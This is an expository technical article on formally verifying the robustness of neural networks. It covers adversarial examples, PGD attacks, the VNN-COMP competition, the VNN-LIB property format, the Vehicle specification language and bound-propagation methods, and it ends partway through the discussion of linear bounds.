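# Formal verification of neural network robustness and the VNN-COMP competition

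## The question a robustness verifier answers

Formal verification of neural network robustness means proving mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the label a neural network gives it. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It takes a trained network and an exactly stated property, and reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest edition, which ended in Lisbon in July, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

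Robustness verification grew out of work on image classifiers by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping the result a legal image. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals.

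Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy small pockets of the input space that random sampling rarely hits. A tester who tries a million noisy copies of an image and sees no error has therefore learned little about how the network handles the worst possible change.

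### From scores to a margin

Most networks in this field are feed-forward ReLU classifiers. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes each unit as taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adding a constant called a bias, and applying an activation function. Here that function is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

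Take an input x₀ and a radius ε. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

label(x) = label(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The set of all such x is the perturbation ball. Its shape depends on how one measures distance, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the vast majority of work uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The "ball" is then a box. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 2/255: each of the 3,072 brightness values can move by up to two of its 255 steps, all of them at once and independently. The Euclidean norm instead takes the square root of the summed squared changes, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room for the others. The two balls differ a great deal in high dimensions. A corner of the CIFAR-10 box is √3072 ≈ 55 times as far from the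 centre, in Euclidean distance, as the middle of one of its faces. (Whether either ball matches the disturbances a system meets in use is a separate matter.)

Labels are awkward to compute with, so verifiers work with scores. Write S(x, k) for the score of class k at input x, and let c be the expected class. The margin against a rival k is

m(x, k) = S(x, c) − S(x, k),

and robustness holds exactly when the smallest value of m(x, k), over all inputs in the ball and all rivals, is above zero. A question about infinitely many labels has become a question about the sign of one number. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) builds this into the network itself by adding a final layer that computes the differences, after which the verifier only has to check the signs of the outputs. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and a single one that catches up anywhere in the ball is enough to sink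 the property. Finding the minimum is another matter, since exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Papers differ in how they choose the expected class c and how they treat ties. The class c may be the true label or the label that the network gives x₀. If the network misclassifies x₀, the property with the true label already fails at x₀. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as a violation, while *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as safe.

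### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. That square is the maximum-norm ball of radius 1 around the origin. There are two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and two classes. Class A always scores 2.5, and class B scores h1 + h2. (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same hidden units and the same sum as their running example, with inputs between 0 and 1.) At the origin B scores 0, so the label is A. Does any point in the square get the label B?

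Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, which leaves four cases.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | B's score | Largest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

B never exceeds 2, and it equals (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. The minimum margin is therefore exactly 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the classifier is locally robust at the origin for ε = 1. Each hidden unit can reach 2, h1 at the corner (1, 1) and h2 at the corner (1, −1), but they cannot both reach it at the same input, because raising x2 raises the input of h1 and lowers the input of h2 by the same amount.

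A shorter proof uses the fact that a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to construct test problems. A sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights is convex, so it is enough to evaluate B at the four corners, where its values are 2, 2, 0 and 0. This proof generally does not extend to trained networks, which also subtract hidden units and so are usually not convex. Checking every corner is also impractical for large inputs, since the CIFAR-10 box has 2 to the power 3,072 corners.

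### Attacks, and what their failure means

If A's score drops to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the origin still gets the label A, but at (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, B scores 2, and the margin is −0.5. The point (1, 0) is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

The standard way to look for such points is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the expected class falls behind its rivals. From a starting point in the ball, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and keeps only the sign of each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign, and puts any coordinate that has left the ball back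 on the boundary:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

It repeats this until the label changes or the step budget runs out.

Suppose PGD starts on the small network at (0.1, 0) with α = 0.5. Both hidden units are active there, so B's score is 2·x1 and depends only on x1. The first step reaches (0.6, 0), where B scores 1.2 and the label is still A. The second step would reach (1.1, 0), which is outside the ball, so PGD clips it to (1, 0), the counterexample.

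If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0) instead, both hidden units return zero at that point and at every point near it, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. The same happens everywhere in the left-hand quarter of the square, where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both negative. It also happens at the exact centre, because software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero. The simplest form of PGD starts at the centre, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025). From any of these points, the attack fails in the same way whether A scores 2.5 or 1.5. The first network is robust and the second is not, so we can't use the failure to distinguish them.

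Random restarts fix this particular case, because ten independent starting points would all land in the dead quarter only about once in a million tries. The evidence for real networks is more mixed. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They conceded that their experiments do not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, which a proof has to exclude.

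*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year, none of which came with a proof. Seven appeared strong because their gradients gave attacks no useful direction, and attacks designed to work around this problem can get past such defences. Zhou and colleagues deliberately created counterexamples that attacks miss. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points inside the ball while resisting attack elsewhere, then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 counterexamples.

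More steps do not necessarily help, either. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step often ends up cycling through the same few points on the boundary of the ball. Once it returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same path forever, so their version stops there, which cuts the number of steps by up to 96%. A cycle proves that this run will never succeed, but the rest of the ball may still contain an adversarial example. When PGD does succeed, it tends to be quick. Against an undefended image classifier, the median attack took three steps.

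Every point an attack tries gives an upper limit on the minimum margin, but proving robustness requires a lower limit above zero. On the original small network, evaluating (1, 0) shows that the minimum margin is at most 0.5, while showing that it is at least 0.5 took the four cases. Li and colleagues describe verification as closing in on the minimum from both sides, with attacks providing upper limits and simplified versions of the network providing lower limits.

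### Three answers, and two promises about them

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) represents a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it has proved robustness, −1 if it has found a counterexample, and 0 if the result is inconclusive. A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, so when tools disagree, VNN-COMP places the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. A proof of robustness usually comes with no comparable evidence, and the user has to trust the method and the code.

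A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every reported counterexample to be genuine. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and so is a PGD attack that answers "unknown" whenever it fails to find a counterexample.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance (a network paired with a property) that it is built to handle. The four-case argument is a small example of a complete method because it covers every combination of active and inactive units. An incomplete verifier computes a lower limit on the margin, which may be below the true minimum. A limit above zero proves the property as conclusively as a complete verifier would, but if the limit is below zero, the property may still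 be true.

That definition depends on the tool having "enough time", but each instance in VNN-COMP has its own time limit. A complete tool that reaches the limit scores no better than one that could never have solved the instance. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write that hard properties often cannot be decided within a reasonable computing budget.

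### From one ball to a whole test set

A proof of local robustness covers one ball around one input. Katz and colleagues saw two drawbacks in this. The result need not carry over to inputs that nobody checked, and somebody has to choose a radius for each input, when a point near the border between two classes can reasonably tolerate less than a point deep inside one. (A verifier can at least search for the largest radius that it can prove, by repeated halving.)

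*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that no classifier that uses more than one label can be locally robust at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. On the small network with A at 1.5, the inputs (0.74, 0) and (0.76, 0) get different labels, and no training method could remove every such pair without making the classifier useless. Definitions of global robustness therefore compare pairs of nearby inputs and allow for boundaries. Katz and colleagues require each class's score to differ by less than a set tolerance between any two nearby inputs in a region. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* gives the network an extra label for abstaining. Athavale and colleagues require the same label for two nearby inputs only when the network is confident about both.

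All of these are harder to verify than the local property. Both inputs can vary, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once, and fewer ReLUs stay on one side of zero over a larger region. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' solver could handle several hundred units for local robustness and a few dozen for global robustness. Athavale and colleagues report that the best earlier verifier for confidence-based global robustness handled 15 ReLUs, and that theirs handles 500 in a wide network or six layers of 50, which are still small networks.

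So in practice researchers check local robustness on a set of test inputs and count. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* is frank that this only estimates robustness elsewhere and guarantees nothing for balls that nobody checked. There are two ways to count. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to break. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated ε. The share that really is robust lies somewhere between the two:

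certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this ordering to check its proofs, since certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack would mean that some proof was wrong. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit, because an input that times out counts as not certified.

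The gap between the two figures depends mostly on the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained "teacher" networks on PGD examples, then "student" networks of the same design with an extra term that rewards provability. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy, no perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
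|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

The "about 0" is extrapolated from the first ten inputs. The verifier proved none of them within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues stopped there, so the figure does not mean that the teachers are fragile. On CIFAR-10, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, while the teacher's could be almost anything up to 72.41%, so it is unknown which is more robust. On the MNIST test set, the student is more robust, though perhaps only slightly, because its proved accuracy of 93.98% exceeds the 93.83% that the teacher keeps under attack, which is an upper bound on the teacher's true robust accuracy.

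## Writing the property down: ONNX, VNN-LIB and Vehicle

In the competition, a verifier receives two files and a time limit. The first file holds the network in ONNX, a standard format for moving trained models between tools. The second holds the property in VNN-LIB, a small language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs.

ONNX represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and whose edges carry tensors (arrays of numbers). The two-input network from the previous section needs four nodes, which multiply the input by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), apply ReLU, multiply by a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and add the bias (2.5, 0). The two outputs are the scores of A and B.

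*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this arrangement with SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose logic solvers, where each file describes its whole problem. A VNN-LIB file can't be interpreted without its network, but the verifier can work on the same model file that engineers deploy, so nobody has to translate the network into logic.

### Why the property is stated backwards

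In VNN-LIB 1.0, names that begin with X stand for inputs and names that begin with Y stand for outputs. The robustness of the small network at the origin, for ε = 1, looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y1 Y0))
```

The operator comes first, so the last line means "B's score is at least A's score". The first four lines describe the perturbation ball, and the last one describes failure. The verifier looks for an input that satisfies all five lines. When A's score is 2.5, no such input exists, because B's score never exceeds 2, so the answer is unsat and the network is robust. When A's score is 1.5, the input (1, 0) satisfies every line, so the answer is sat.

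Robustness is a claim about every input in the ball, whereas solvers of this kind search for one set of values that fits some constraints. Negation turns one into the other. The *Marabou Tutorial*, which teaches the use of a verifier called Marabou, gives the general form: for an input condition φ, an output property ψ and a network N, decide whether some x satisfies

φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(N(x)).

Any x that the solver finds is then a counterexample.

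If someone forgets the negation and writes `(> Y0 Y1)` in the last line, the verifier returns sat for both versions of the network, because A wins at the origin in both. That result is useless but at least looks wrong, whereas a mistake in the input lines can be worse. If the two bounds on X0 are swapped, X0 must be at least 1 and at most −1. No input meets both conditions, so the verifier correctly returns unsat for the file as written, and every network passes.

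The choice between `>=` and `>` in the last line also settles how to treat a tie between two classes, on which papers disagree.

With more than two classes, the network fails if any rival catches up, so the rivals go into a single disjunction. For a third class C with score Y2, the last line becomes

```
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

Within a single file, the comparisons have to go inside an `or` because a solver must satisfy all assertions together. Two separate assertions would describe an input where B and C both score at least as high as A. Suppose A scores 1.5 and C always scores 0. No input satisfies both assertions, so the solver returns unsat despite the counterexample at (1, 0), where B wins. A ten-class problem needs either nine comparisons inside the `or` or nine separate files, one for each rival, all of which have to come back unsat.

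Real files are long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so describing the ball around it takes 6,144 bounds. The bounds are plain numbers, and neither ε nor the original image has to appear in the file.

### What version 1.0 left open

The competition adopted VNN-LIB in its second edition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the language was simple enough for every team to write its own parser, and the parsers came to accept slightly different variants of the language. Roy and colleagues describe these variants as mutually incompatible. No formal grammar defined which was correct. The two papers' descriptions of the old language are also hard to reconcile. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one.

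Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input tensor and one output tensor, so people who wanted to check anything else had to alter the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark, for instance, compares a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with a simpler linear model. The permitted output therefore depends on the input. Its proposers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. In ml4acopf, a power grid benchmark, some constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the proposers built the calculation of each constraint violation into the network.

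For properties that involve several networks, the usual workaround was to merge the ONNX files into one. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that a solver can no longer detect when two parts of it are copies of the same network and could share bounds.

Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. The author of a VNN-LIB 1.0 file could not specify which kind of arithmetic the answer should apply to. The format also lacked a formal semantics, a rule that derives the exact mathematical problem from the text of a file. Without one, nobody could prove that a solver, or a tool that writes files for solvers, was correct.

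### Version 2.0 and the network theory

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, together with shared parsers for several programming languages. In tests, these ran between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing solvers. After a line that gives the version, the small network's property now reads:

```
(declare-network f
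  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The declaration names the network and states the type and shape of each tensor. The user supplies the ONNX file separately when calling the solver, so engineers can re-export a model with different internal names without changing the property.

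ONNX was the hard part of designing VNN-LIB. It has no formal semantics, and a constraint on the output Y[1] has an exact meaning only if the network does. A working group has been preparing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. ONNX also keeps changing, and the designers did not want to update VNN-LIB for each release.

Roy and colleagues deal with this through what they call a network theory, a list of what a model format has to supply before VNN-LIB can refer to it: which number types exist, what counts as a tensor and as a model, how to refer to a node's output, what function the model computes for that output, and how comparison and arithmetic work on its numbers. The rules of VNN-LIB mention only the items on this list. If a future ONNX release adds a new kind of floating-point number, the list has to change but VNN-LIB doesn't. In principle,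 the list could describe PyTorch's file format instead.

They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, which checks that its grammar, types and semantics fit together. However, the standard relies on ONNX to define the function that the model computes, and for now ONNX does so only informally. If two verifiers interpret an ONNX operation differently, VNN-LIB 2.0 can't be used to determine which is correct.

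The types specify how the solver should treat rounding. A property declared with `float32` is about the network as computed in that arithmetic, and the type rules forbid mixing it with, say, `float16` in one expression. The type `real`, used above, explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, and the property's author accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Many existing solvers work this way, and Roy and colleagues did not want to declare them non-compliant, so they made the property's author choose.

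A query can also constrain values inside the network, such as the code that an encoder passes to a decoder. The query's author declares a hidden tensor and identifies it by its name in the ONNX file, so re-exporting the network can break the query if that name changes. Networks may have several inputs, such as a photograph and its metadata, and several outputs. The grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no trigonometric functions, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its workaround.

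### A property that needs two runs

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. An engineer might want this of a network that predicts wear from hours of use. No single run of the network can violate the property, since a violation consists of two inputs and their two outputs. In VNN-LIB 2.0 the author declares the network twice. For B's score and the first input of the small network:

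```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))

(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[1] V[1]))
```

The rest of the file consists of bounds that keep both inputs in the square. The assertions describe two inputs that differ only in the first coordinate, where the input with the larger x1 gives B the lower score. B's score is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and neither term falls as x1 rises, so no such pair exists and the answer is unsat.

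The same query for the second coordinate is sat. At (0, −1) B scores 1, and at (0, 0) it scores 0.

The `equal-to` line requires both declarations to use the same model file, and it indicates that whatever the solver derives about one copy may help with the other. To settle the first query, the solver has to track how the two runs relate. Bounding them separately is not enough, because B's score ranges from 0 to 2 in each run, and those bounds allow the first score to exceed the second. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

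The 2026 competition adopted the new format faster than the new kinds of property. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track, which consists of those that at least half the participants voted for, came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0, so version 1.0, with its workarounds, could express everything in them. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, came in version 2.0 alone. Two of them use networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to test monotonicity and pairs of isomorphic networks. The four have 50 instances each, for a total of 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, or about 6%.

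Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of the VNN-LIB 2.0 files and reverted to version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support. PyRAT, which came third, added support for multiple inputs and networks. SobolBox read only version 1.0, and Agate's parser did not yet accept strict inequalities. The organisers aim to drop version 1.0 next year.

### The embedding gap

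A formal language makes a property exact, but the property still concerns the raw numbers that enter and leave the network, and engineers rarely think in those numbers. For example, a training script might rescale pixel brightness from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. If whoever writes the VNN-LIB file forgets this and uses a radius of 2/255, the verifier will prove robustness only for changes of up to 1/255 in the original image. The file would still be valid, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake.

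Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the underlying problem the embedding gap. They model a program containing a neural network f as a chain of three steps. Ordinary code e converts a real-world quantity into the network's input, f computes an output, and ordinary code u converts that output back. People care about the behaviour of the whole chain and of the system around it, but a verifier handles only f.

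Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, in a cross-wind. A network receives the current and the previous reading of the car's sideways position and chooses a change in sideways velocity. The safety claim is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, by induction over time, that this follows from a condition on the controller alone. Write p for the current reading, q for the previous one and y for the controller's output. Whenever p and q are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the controller must ensure that

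−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25.

The network never sees p or q, though. The code in front of it maps positions from the range −4 to 4 onto the range 0 to 1, so its inputs are x0 = (p + 4)/8 and x1 = (q + 4)/8. Substituting p = 8·x0 − 4 and q = 8·x1 − 4 turns the condition into

2.75 < 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y < 5.25,

for x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Because the query has to describe failure, and the expression can be too low or too high, the condition becomes two queries. This is easy enough to do by hand for two inputs. For an image classifier with tens of thousands of them it is not, and somebody also has to prove that the numbers in the queries really correspond to the metres in the safety argument. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. Proof assistants can, but the user would have to write out the huge low-level property inside them.

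In practice, engineers write the property separately for training, for verification and for the proof about the surrounding system, and judge informally that all the versions agree. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues made a wider argument in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, presented at the ESOP conference in 2025. Daggitt and colleagues summarise it as a call for better programming-language tools and practices in the field, whose problems include the embedding gap, specification languages without rigorous semantics, missing proof certificates, the gap between a network and its implementation, and weak support for training a network towards a property. Several of the people who wrote the paper also help organise VNN-COMP, which may be one reason the competition adopted the new standard within months.

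### One robustness specification in Vehicle

Vehicle is a language and compiler for writing the property once, in the terms of the real problem. The following specification of local robustness for MNIST digits is a condensed variant of the one in Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter:

```
@network
score : Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

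near : Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Bool
near x centre = forall i j .
  -epsilon <= x ! i ! j - centre ! i ! j <= epsilon

legal : Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Bool
legal x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

robustAt : Tensor Real [28, 28] -> Index 10 -> Bool
robustAt centre c = forall x . near x centre and legal x =>
  (forall k . k != c => score x ! c > score x ! k)
```

The exclamation mark selects an element, so `x ! i ! j` is the pixel in row i and column j. The first declaration introduces a network with 28 × 28 inputs and ten output scores, and the user attaches an ONNX file to it later. `near` is the perturbation ball in the maximum norm. `legal` keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get lighter. The last definition states local robustness in ordinary mathematical form, without negation: for every legal x in the ball, class c scores higher than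 every other class k.

To check a whole data set, the user adds a `@property` that applies `robustAt` to each image and its label. The tutorial recommends the keyword `foreach`, which gives a separate verdict for each image. Using `forall` would give a single verdict, which would be false if even one image were non-robust.

The compiler negates the property, so "every rival class scores lower for every x" becomes "for some x, some rival class does not score lower". It splits this into nine queries per image, one for each rival class. Vehicle runs the verifier on all nine and uses the answers to determine whether the original property holds. In the tutorial's example, with ε = 0.005 and two images, the verifier finds no counterexample in any of the eighteen queries. If the verifier finds one, Vehicle translates it back into the terms of the specification, such as positions in metres in the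 car example.

To do this, Vehicle eliminates the real-world variables by rewriting them in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, as in the substitution for p and q above. It uses standard methods for systems of linear equations and inequalities. This procedure explains some of the limits given on the *Verifying a specification* page of Vehicle's manual. A property may not multiply a quantified variable by itself or by another quantified variable, which rules out a ball in the Euclidean norm. It also may not put "there exists" inside "for every", as in "for every output y there is an input that produces it".

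The compiler can also turn the same specification into a loss function for training, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the property. A low loss does not guarantee that the property holds, so the verifier still has to check the trained network. The compiler can also export the specification to a proof assistant such as Agda. The car's network, for example, appears in Agda as an unproved assumption, tied to a record of Vehicle's verification result. Agda checks that record by comparing a hash of the ONNX file with the stored one, so if someone retrains the network, the safety proof stops compiling until they verify the network again.

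Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translations into verifier queries and loss functions preserve the meaning of a specification. They have not proved this for the export to proof assistants, so users have to trust that step. Users also have to trust Vehicle's report that the verifier succeeded, because Agda does not check it. The semantics also assumes real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones.

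Daggitt and colleagues believe the car example is the first complete, modular proof of such a program to combine an automatic verifier with a proof assistant, though they also call it a toy example. They concede that Vehicle does not apply easily to computer vision or language, where nobody can write down what correct behaviour is. An ε-ball around a photograph partly substitutes for that missing specification, and for this kind of property the embedding gap is mostly a matter of scaling the pixels correctly.

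### Which verifiers Vehicle can call

Vehicle's manual and the 2026 version of its README list one supported verifier, Marabou, which was not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* page lists the winner, α,β-CROWN, under "Rejected", with a date in April 2023 and the reason "limited compatibility, no versioning or distribution". The page does not mention Vibecheck or PyRAT, which came second and third. It lists NNV and nnenum, which came fifth and eleventh, as under consideration.

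Users therefore cannot call any of the leading verifiers from Vehicle, and relying on Marabou limits what they can check. According to the tutorial, Marabou accepts only one occurrence of a network per specification, which would exclude the monotonicity query above, even though the Vehicle language can express it.

As a partial workaround, a user can have Vehicle write its queries as VNN-LIB files and run α,β-CROWN on those by hand. But the manual describes no command for reading the answers back into Vehicle, so the user has to combine them manually and loses the link to the proof assistant.

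CAISAR, a comparable specification tool, has configurations for both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Daggitt and colleagues argue that it focuses on making verifiers interchangeable and does not close the embedding gap or support training. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, since CAISAR's release notes mention an example with explicit functions for normalising inputs and converting them back.

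VNN-LIB 2.0 could make it easier to connect more verifiers because it includes a standard command-line interface through which a verifier must report what it supports. The VNN-LIB project has begun to collect these reports in a database that users can search for verifiers that support the operations and kind of arithmetic a problem needs.

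## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

To find a lower limit on the margin, most verifiers start with bound propagation, which passes limits on the inputs through the network one layer at a time. Each step keeps the limits valid but may loosen them. Methods differ in how much information they carry from one layer to the next, and carrying more takes more time and memory.

The small two-input network shows what each method loses. Its two hidden units take inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 and output h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2). When A scores 2.5, the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2, and its true minimum over the square is 0.5.

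### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

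In the small network, each input has centre 0 and radius 1, so z1 and z2 each get centre 0 and radius 2, and h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. Their sum is at most 4, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to show that the margin is positive.

The intervals for h1 and h2 are exact, but IBP introduces an error when it adds them. The shared inputs prevent h1 and h2 from both reaching 2 at once, and the intervals don't record this dependence. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a minimal example: if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2.

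This loss compounds with depth, even without any ReLUs. Applying the small network's first weight matrix twice doubles both inputs, so each output ranges from −2 to 2, but IBP gives −4 to 4. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and IBP gives −1,024 to 1,024.

IBP takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues tighten its bounds without extra computation by merging the last layer with the margin calculation. Suppose A scored 2.5 + h1 while B still scored h1 + h2. Bounding the two scores separately again gives a margin of at least −1.5, but subtracting first cancels h1 and leaves 2.5 − h2, which is at least 0.5. Gowal and colleagues concede that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, and they use them mainly to train networks on which the bounds turn out tight.

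### A line above and a line below

A tighter approach describes each neuron's limits as linear formulas in the network's inputs, so that shared inputs can cancel. Weighted sums cause no difficulty, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is itself linear. A ReLU causes none either if the limits l and u on its input z show that it stays on one side of zero, since it then equals z or 0 throughout. For an unstable neuron, where l is negative and u is positive, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

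αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built a method called CROWN on such lines. DeepPoly, which appeared in 2019, is "mathematically identical" to it, according to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Both work backwards from the output:

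1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of those outputs with a line in its own input z. For a lower limit on the margin, an output with a positive weight gets its lower line and an output with a negative weight gets its upper line.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that produces it from the layer before, and return to step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.

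In the small network, both hidden outputs have weight −1 in the margin, so both get their upper lines. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, which gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

The terms in x2 have cancelled, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The lower bound is still negative, but it is only 1 below the true minimum, compared with 2 for IBP. If A scored 3.1, backward substitution would give a lower bound of 0.1 and prove the property, while IBP would give −0.9.

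For a network with n inputs, the method ends with a formula a·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over a maximum-norm ball of radius ε around x₀ needs no search:

a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

For a Euclidean ball, the length of the vector a takes the place of the sum.

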